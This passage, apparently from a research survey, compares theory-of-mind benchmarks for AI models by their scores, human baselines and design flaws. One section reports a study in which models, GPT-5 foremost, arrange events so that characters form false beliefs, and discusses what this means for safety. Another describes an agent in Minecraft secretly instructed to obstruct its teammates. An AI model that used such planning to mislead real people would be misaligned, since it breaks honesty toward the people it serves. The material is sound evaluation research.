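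Gemini 3.1 Pro also had an advantage because it wrote the scenarios, so the expected answers reflect its own associations between words and professions. This can't explain its whole lead, since the words for a tailor and a surgeon are fairly obvious, but scenarios from another source would make the comparison fairer.

### Making someone believe something

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reverse the usual task. They give a model a list of beliefs, and the model has to arrange events so that other characters form them. They use ExploreToM's belief-tracking program to check whether the model has succeeded.

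One set of goals is that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, that Olivia is in the cafeteria, and that the laptop is in the reception. The solution has three steps:

1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Move Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception while she is away.

Harder tasks combine up to three such sets of goals or involve second-order beliefs, such as making Liam wrong about what Ava believes. The model can only move people and objects or change an object's state, for example by charging a laptop, so it can't change anyone's beliefs by talking to them.

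Slater and colleagues ran 600 tasks, 440 of which required at least one false belief. They also made a question-and-answer version of each task, in which the model read a story in which the goals were met and answered questions about it. A model had to achieve every goal to pass a task, and answer every question correctly to pass the question-and-answer version. The percentages below are derived from the paper's counts and statistics.

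| | Producing true beliefs | Producing false beliefs | Answering questions (false beliefs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 89.4 | 54.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

The four newer models scored within eight points of one another on the questions but differed by up to 46 points when they had to act. GPT-5 had the lowest score of the four as an observer and by far the highest as a participant. These results are better evidence for Riemer and colleagues' view than the rock, paper, scissors results, because both versions of each task concern the same beliefs.

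The two Haiku models matched people at producing true beliefs but almost never produced a false one. A player can create many true beliefs just by making every change in front of everyone, but to create a false belief, the player has to control which changes someone doesn't see.

On 74 of the 440 false-belief tasks, GPT-5 failed the questions but succeeded at the task. On 62, it answered the questions correctly but failed the task. If answering the questions were a necessary step towards acting, the first outcome would be rare. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may have made the acting format easier for GPT-5. The story in the questions may also have been harder to follow than a plan GPT-5 had made itself.

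The human scores come from 40 people recruited through the research website Prolific, who attempted 15 tasks each. Two practice tasks had first screened out anyone who couldn't produce a simple false belief. The models worked in text, but Slater and colleagues had people drag characters and objects around a picture, because people in a pilot study did unexpectedly badly with text. Part of GPT-5's 25-point lead may therefore reflect how easily people and the model could use their interfaces, or people losing patience during the 50-minute session. People's success at producing false beliefs varied less than GPT-5's across the five settings, which included a hospital and a wedding reception. The standard deviation was about 2 percentage points for people and 4 for GPT-5.

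Slater and colleagues take it as a good sign for safety that models are better at producing true beliefs than false ones, since false beliefs are more likely to do harm. But the difference is only eight points for GPT-5, compared with 35 for people. The test doesn't show whether a model would choose to deceive anyone, because the researchers set every goal.

The characters are also unusually easy to manage, because they go wherever the model sends them and don't question why someone keeps moving the laptop. The instructions list the beliefs to produce, so the model doesn't have to infer that anyone's knowledge matters. A harder version could give the model an ordinary goal, such as organising a surprise party, and have it work out that the guest of honour mustn't see the cake.

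## Larger groups, films and recorded interaction

With three or more people in a scene, a character can share a secret with one person and hide it from another, as guests do before a surprise party. Some benchmark designers have added people to simulated worlds, where a program determines what everyone knows. Others have used films, which provide faces, voices and shared history, but someone has to decide afterwards what each character was thinking.

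### Helping one listener and obstructing another

*ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) places three or four agents on a grid. Each agent starts with some of four pieces of information, such as the ingredients of a dish, and knows what the others started with. An agent can move or say one piece of information, which only nearby agents can hear.

In one of the five tasks, an agent wants to help one colleague and obstruct another. In an example with invented names and ingredients, Ana knows that a dish contains bread, salad, tomato and meat. Ben knows only about the bread and salad, and Cleo knows about everything except the meat. Ana wants Ben to learn more and Cleo to learn nothing. Cleo then steps next to Ben.

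| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Percept | Can Ben and Cleo now talk to each other? | Yes |
| Belief | What does Ana think Cleo is missing? | Meat |
| Intention | Which ingredient will Ana mention? | Tomato |

If Ana mentioned the meat, Ben could pass it on to Cleo. She therefore needs an ingredient that Ben lacks and Cleo already has:

{tomato, meat} ∩ {bread, salad, tomato} = {tomato}

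At the lunch, Dave also has to choose words for two listeners at once. But Ana can't lie or use her tone of voice, and the prompt states what she wants, so the test-taker doesn't have to infer her motives.

The main score counts a situation only if the test-taker answers all three questions correctly. Twenty people answered 45 questions each, which gives 60 sets of answers per task. The table compares these people with the best model given the grid as a picture and the best model given it as text.

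| Task | People, picture | o4-mini, picture | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to approach after hearing a remark | 85.0 | 8.8 | 42.5 |
| Choose whom to approach after two others talk out of earshot | 78.3 | 4.0 | 13.2 |
| Help someone who has just heard an unknown fact | 83.3 | 32.8 | 61.8 |
| Keep everyone from learning anything new | 81.7 | 25.5 | 61.3 |
| Help one agent and obstruct another | 73.3 | 25.5 | 71.8 |
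| **Average** | 80.3 | 19.3 | 50.1 |

Claude almost matched people on Ana's task when it was given the grid as text. GPT-4o averaged 41% with the text and 12% with the picture, although both contain the same information. Much of the gap between people and models on the picture version must therefore come from the models' difficulty reading the picture.

The percept questions support the same conclusion. With the picture, o4-mini got only 15% to 34% of them right, depending on the task, compared with 50% for random guessing. The agents in the percept question are close enough to hear each other in every task, so o4-mini was systematically judging them to be too far apart. Having the agents always within earshot is also a flaw in the test, because a model that assumed everyone hears everything would get every percept question right. Adding scenes in which the two agents are out of earshot would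 fix this.

Some low scores may reflect scoring failures rather than poor reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below chance on nearly every question type, even in the text version, probably because the scoring program couldn't parse many of its answers.

The hardest task for models involves a conversation between two people that Ana sees but can't hear. She knows what information each speaker lacked and that both want to share, so she should conclude that each has told the other what they were missing. People answered 88% of the task's belief questions correctly, while Claude answered 21% correctly with text. Bortoletto and colleagues read the answers of a smaller model, Llama 3.2 11B, and found that it usually ignored the rule that agents know what the others started with.

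### Three players in a game world

In *SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), three AI agents play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. The agents, Jack, Jane and John, have to make an item together, such as a boat, and decide by written chat who does what. In 15 of the 35 games, Jane secretly tries to delay the other two, for example by chatting about something irrelevant.

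The benchmark has 1,225 questions with three options each. For 1,050 of them, the model takes the place of one player and receives the chat, along with that player's screenshots and private feedback from the game. It then answers a question about what it believes one of the players has. For instance, a player may announce a plan to collect three oak logs and later mention having two. The right answer is two, but models often answered three.

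The other 175 questions are for an outside observer who watches a subtitled video of the whole game. They are about what the team was trying to make, who made the first one and what a given player did.

| | People | Best model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing one of the agents | 90.0 | 59.5 | 33.3 |
| Watching the whole game | 93.3 | 82.9 | 33.3 |

The best model in both rows is GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt. Without that prompt, it scored 35.6% as a player, barely above guessing. Many errors were bookkeeping mistakes. For example, a player who has 12 planks and uses four to make a crafting table has eight left, but models still answered 12.

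These questions test less theory of mind than the setting would allow. Fan and colleagues had three experts write the labels, and the answers about what players have came from the game's inventory. The correct answer is therefore what Jane really has, even if Jack has good reason to believe something else. No question type covers who is obstructing the team or whether Jack suspects Jane. Such questions could be written from the record of each game, which includes Jane's secret instructions and everything Jack saw.

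### Questions that people wrote about short films

*MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) has 2,344 four-option questions about 168 short films of around 15 minutes each. It uses seven categories: knowledge, emotions, desires, beliefs, intentions, percepts and non-literal communication. The paper explains these with examples, including a mother who pretends to be surprised by a birthday cake she helped to plan, because she thinks her daughter believes it is a surprise.

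Sixteen annotators watched whole films and wrote the questions and correct answers, each specialising in two or three categories. Other annotators then wrote the wrong options and flagged questions that were unclear or too subjective. Only one person wrote each correct answer, though the researchers also reviewed the material.

It is hard to write wrong options that don't give away the right answer. In a pilot study, small models picked the right answer 55% to 61% of the time without seeing any of the film. For the final version, a language model therefore answered each new question six times from the wording alone, with the options in a different order each time. If it was right at least five times, the system flagged the options as biased. This still lets many guessable questions through. If the model has a 60% chance of guessing a question correctly on each independent attempt, the system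 will flag that question only 23% of the time.

The table shows how well four models with seven or eight billion parameters did with the question alone, with a transcript of the scene added, and with both the transcript and the picture added.

| Model | Question only | With dialogue | With dialogue and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 40.1 | 45.6 | 52.0 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 36.3 | 45.4 | 51.8 |
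| LongVA 7B | 34.9 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| **Average** | 36.8 | 42.7 | 48.2 |

Guessing would give 25%, and on average the wording of the questions raised these models' scores above that by about as much as the dialogue and picture together did. The dialogue added six points and the picture another five or six. Villa-Cueva and colleagues call the gain from the picture modest, but for these models it was nearly as large as the gain from the dialogue. The best model in their study, LLaVA-Video 72B, scored 62.1% with the dialogue and 67.7% when the picture was added.

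The picture helped most on questions that annotators had marked as depending on body language, where it added about eight points. Tone of voice seems to have helped very little. Three models could take either a transcript or the soundtrack along with the picture, and each model's score changed by at most two points between the two. These models would probably miss what Dave's flat voice adds to "Oh, Karin, surely."

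The human score of 86% comes from one person who answered 100 questions. It shows that the official answers usually make sense to an outsider, but not how much scores vary from person to person.

Later models have not clearly done better. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, report 70.7% for GPT-4o, 64.8% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 63.0% for GPT-5.2. They describe the input as video frames, so their scores may not be comparable with those in the table. Telling the models to think step by step lowered the scores of seven of the nine models. Park and colleagues also tried a three-stage prompt, in which the model describes what is visible, works out the situation and then applies social conventions. This prompt raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's score to 71.3% but didn't help GPT-5.2.

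### What happens over longer stretches

Friends at a lunch draw on years of shared history, and a viewer of a film can draw on the earlier scenes. Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested whether models benefit from this by showing them either the scene in question, which lasts 42 seconds on average, or everything from the start of the film up to that point, about six and a half minutes. These are averages for the six models that take video and transcripts:

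| | Dialogue only | Dialogue and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Scene in question | 47.5 | 53.6 |
| From the start of the film | 48.6 | 50.9 |

Given both video and dialogue, every model did worse on the longer stretch. With dialogue alone, five of the six did slightly better on it, so the longer story doesn't explain the drop. A more likely cause is the wider gaps between video frames. Each model got 64 evenly spaced frames whatever the length, which is one every 0.7 seconds for the average scene but one every six seconds for the longer stretch. A glance like Joan's would often fall between two frames.

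Feature films offer much longer histories. For *MovieGraph-ToM*, a benchmark presented in 2026, Wei, Ni and colleagues generated about 65,600 questions from films and their screenplays. They report using 30 films, but their totals and per-film averages imply 39.

Language models largely built the answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro used each film's script and stills to propose a graph of who believes, wants or causes what. At least two other models checked each proposed link, and if they disagreed, a human expert or a specially trained model decided. About 47% of the proposed mental states remained after this review. The questions form trees, in which a first question about a character's motives leads to follow-ups that depend on the answer.

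For each question, the models receive the relevant excerpt from the script and at most five stills, not the whole film. Because the excerpt already contains the right scene, the benchmark doesn't show whether a model could remember a remark from an hour earlier. The script also describes actions, so some of the interpreting is already done for the model, much as it is when the English version of Triangle-COPA names a push or a chase.

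Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 92.0%, but it had an advantage because it drafted the answer key. DeepSeek-V3, which can't process images, scored 87.8% and came fifth of ten, ahead of several models that can. This suggests that the stills add little, though a direct test would compare the same model's scores with and without them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.4% on "single-choice" questions to 70.8% on "multiple-choice" ones. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to well-made wrong options, but their scoring may partly explain it. If multiple-choice questions can have several correct options, a model has to judge every option correctly. A model that judges each of four options correctly 92% of the time would get all four right only 72% of the time (0.92⁴).

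They also conclude that models recognise good answers more easily than they write them. But 30% of the score for a written answer depends on how many words it shares with the official one, and the pass mark is 0.7, so a good answer in different words can fail. For example, if the judging model gives an answer 0.9 out of 1 and the shared-word score is 0.2, the total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

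### How a husband thinks his wife feels

*AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning about emotions that depend on what one person thinks another knows. In its main example, a woman sees a forged medical report that says her husband is infertile. He knows what she has read, so he expects her to feel wronged. Later he sees her find the real report and expects her to feel disbelief and guilt. The model has to say how he thinks she feels before her reaction is visible, so it can't answer by reading her face.

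The paper's videos are acted, though it lists them as "real-world". Most are short dramas or clips from films and television series, taken from Douyin, TikTok and YouTube. The test set has 1,922 questions and 258 videos that average six minutes.

A language model extracted the events, relationships and mental states from each video, and others used them to write the questions and answers. To find questions that give themselves away, the researchers had a language model assign a probability to each of the four options without seeing the video. They scored the result by its entropy:

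score = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + p₄ log p₄) / log 4

The score is 1, which is ideal, if the model gives every option 25%, and 0.68 if it gives one option 70% and the others 10% each. Automatic filtering for such biases cut the questions from 4,174 to 2,340. Four students then checked the remaining questions against the videos and removed another 418.

| | Questions about one person | Nested emotions |
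|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, picture only | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.5, picture and subtitles | 76.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, picture only | 69.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, picture and subtitles | 73.9 | 51.8 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |

People got 84.6% of the nested questions right. Their sample seems to have had 110 of these, which gives a 95% interval of about 77% to 90%, so the gap between people and models is too large to be chance. But the models saw 64 silent stills, roughly one every six seconds, and the subtitles didn't show how anyone spoke. If the people watched the videos with sound, as seems likely, they had far more information.

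Some questions come in pairs, one set before an event and one after it. Models were more likely to get only the later question right than only the earlier one. Hu, Jin and colleagues infer that the models used what the video revealed later instead of what the character knew at the time. In the example, a model making this mistake would say the husband expects guilt before his wife has seen the real report. This is the same kind of mistake as saying where Sally's marble really is when asked where she thinks it is.

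### The benchmarks compared

The next table sets the main benchmarks against features of a real group conversation. FANToM, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM are included for comparison.

| Benchmark | People | Speech | Faces and gestures | Relationships | Length | Model's role | Source of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | Up to 5 at once | Transcript | None | Strangers | About 25 turns | Observer | Script and GPT-4, with human checks |
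| MMToM-QA | 1 | None | Simulated movement | None | One household search | Observer | Program |
| MuMA-ToM | 2 | Captions | Simulated movement | Helping, hindering or indifferent | 36 seconds | Observer | Program |
| ToM-SSI | 3–4 | One fact at a time | None | Helpful or obstructive, as stated | A few events | Observer | Program |
| SoMi-ToM | 3 | Written chat | Game figures | Teammates, one sometimes disloyal | 1.5 to 8 minutes | Player or observer | Game inventory and experts |
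| MoMentS | Varies | Soundtrack or transcript | Actors | Shown in the story | 42 seconds or 6.5 minutes | Observer | One annotator, with reviews |
| MovieGraph-ToM | Varies | Script | Up to five stills | Shown in the story | Script excerpt | Observer | Language models, with some expert checks |
| AffToM | Several | Subtitles, optional | Actors | Family, work, romance and others | 6 minutes | Observer | Language models, with student checks |

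Only SoMi-ToM puts the model in a character's place, and even there the model answers questions instead of playing. Other video benchmarks don't test participation either. *PsycheMME*, a benchmark from October 2026, compares itself with earlier ones, including the 41,206-question ToM-Video and the smaller Social Genome, SIV-Bench and R³-Bench. According to the paper, none of these four measures whether a model knows when to speak or what to say.

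Every benchmark in the table that shows human faces uses actors. Recordings of people who aren't acting are rarer. *EgoToM* (2025) uses five-minute clips from Ego4D, a collection of everyday video from wearable cameras. Human narrators had already described the actions in each clip, and a language model generated the questions from these descriptions. The questions are mostly about the person wearing the camera, so they barely test reasoning about groups. The benchmark excludes clips in which a narrator marked something as uncertain, which probably removed some of the moments that people find hard to read.

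The survey *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes another source, ToMCAT, which comes from videos of children doing tangram puzzles with help from a social robot. The children weren't following a script, but doing a puzzle with a robot is very different from having lunch with three colleagues.

### Actors, familiar plots and disputed answers

Actors make feelings easy for an audience to notice, so a frightened character on screen may look more obviously frightened than a real person would. A film of the lunch would probably also cut to a close-up of Karin shaking her head, to show the viewer that it matters. An onlooker at the next table would have to notice it while Dave was talking. None of these benchmarks measures how much such cues help. One way to test this would be to film the same scene with a fixed camera in the corner and compare the scores.

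A model may also know the plot already, particularly with MovieGraph-ToM, because well-known films have reviews, summaries and published scripts. Wei and colleagues report no test for memorised plots. An evaluator could check by giving the model only the questions, the film's title and the characters' names, and counting how many it still gets right.

Villa-Cueva and colleagues reduced the risk of models having memorized the plots by using little-known short films, which earlier researchers had found leak much less into language models than a sitcom such as *Friends*. AffToM's filter may also catch some memorized plots, since it looks for questions that a model can answer without the video. But it can catch only what the filtering model has memorized, and a larger model may have memorized more.

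The third difficulty is that a film doesn't record what its characters think. The writer may have left a motive open on purpose, and viewers may reasonably disagree about it. Villa-Cueva and colleagues told annotators to avoid overly subjective questions, which makes the answer key more reliable but excludes questions such as whether a character was being kind.

For AffToM, the four students rated 100 questions for quality, and their average rating had a reliability of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Averaging hides some disagreement, since by the standard formula a single student's rating would have a reliability of only 0.82 / (4 − 3 × 0.82) = 0.53. In a separate check of agreement on answers rather than quality, five people answered the same 30 questions, and no two of them differed on more than three. People therefore seem to agree on the answers to most of the questions that survived the filtering.

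Some disagreement comes from having to choose one option, which *LF-VideoQA* (2026) avoids by asking for long answers to 6,327 questions about what characters know and believe. Each question has a list of claims that a correct answer should make, each tied to scenes in the screenplay. For the lunch, the list might include that Peter hasn't heard the news, that Karin doesn't want him to know yet and that Dave is covering for her. A scorer could then see that a model's answer included the first two claims but missed the third. The list still has to treat one reading of Dave's remark as correct.

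### What artificial tests can isolate

Suppose a model watches a film of the lunch and wrongly concludes that Dave really expects Karin to lead the project. The answer alone doesn't show why the model got it wrong. It may have missed the shake of the head because that happened between two stills, lost track of who was speaking, or forgotten that Peter was out of the room. It may also have recognised all of this and still taken Dave literally.

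An evaluator can narrow this down by removing parts of the film, as Villa-Cueva and colleagues did with the picture and the earlier scenes. But changing one fact, such as whether Peter was in the room, requires filming the scene again. In ToM-SSI, a designer can move Cleo one square further away without changing anything else. Its text version also separates reading the picture from reasoning about the agents, so GPT-4o's fall from 41% to 12% can be traced to the picture.

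Bortoletto and colleagues defend synthetic worlds by arguing that real situations require common sense that models don't fully have. When a model fails in such a situation, it is hard to tell whether it reasoned badly about minds or lacked common sense. This argument was stronger for the models of 2024 than it is now, but it still applies when someone needs to know why a model failed.

The drawback is that people at a real lunch need that common sense, and they have to notice what matters without a prompt that lists everyone's knowledge and attitudes. A model could pass separate tests of sight, memory and belief tracking but still fail to combine these skills in time to understand Dave. A filmed test can reveal that failure, even if it can't explain why the model failed.

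### Whether artificial scores predict natural ones

People who build artificial tests usually hope that models that score higher on them will also understand real people better. The direct way to check is to give many models both an artificial test and a test of understanding real people, then correlate the scores. No known study has done this for theory of mind.

Hu, Jin and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on questions about acted videos. Its score on AffToM's nested emotions rose from 37.2% to 50.6%, and its score on Hi-ToM, the text test of nested beliefs, rose from 43.8% to 50.3%. This indirect evidence suggests that the two kinds of test may draw on some of the same skills, though the model may just have become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

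This result also shows transfer from filmed material to an artificial test. To rely on an artificial test, a designer needs evidence of transfer in the other direction, such as a model that trains on simulated scenes and then improves on recordings of real people.

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so scores on a grid world and a film test could rise together for that reason alone. A correlation study would need to include a test of ordinary video comprehension and check whether grid-world scores still predict film-test scores after controlling for it.

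They would also need many models. If ten models show a correlation of 0.5 between two tests, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, which is too wide to be informative. With 40 models, the interval narrows to 0.2 to 0.7. Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on false-belief stories, so a study of that size is feasible, at least with text.

The result of comparing a film test with an artificial one could depend on the version of the artificial test. In ToM-SSI's text version, GPT-4o averaged 41% and the small Qwen2-VL 7B only 5%. With the picture, GPT-4o scored 12% and Qwen 13%. A film test that ranked GPT-4o well above Qwen would agree with the text version but not with the picture version.
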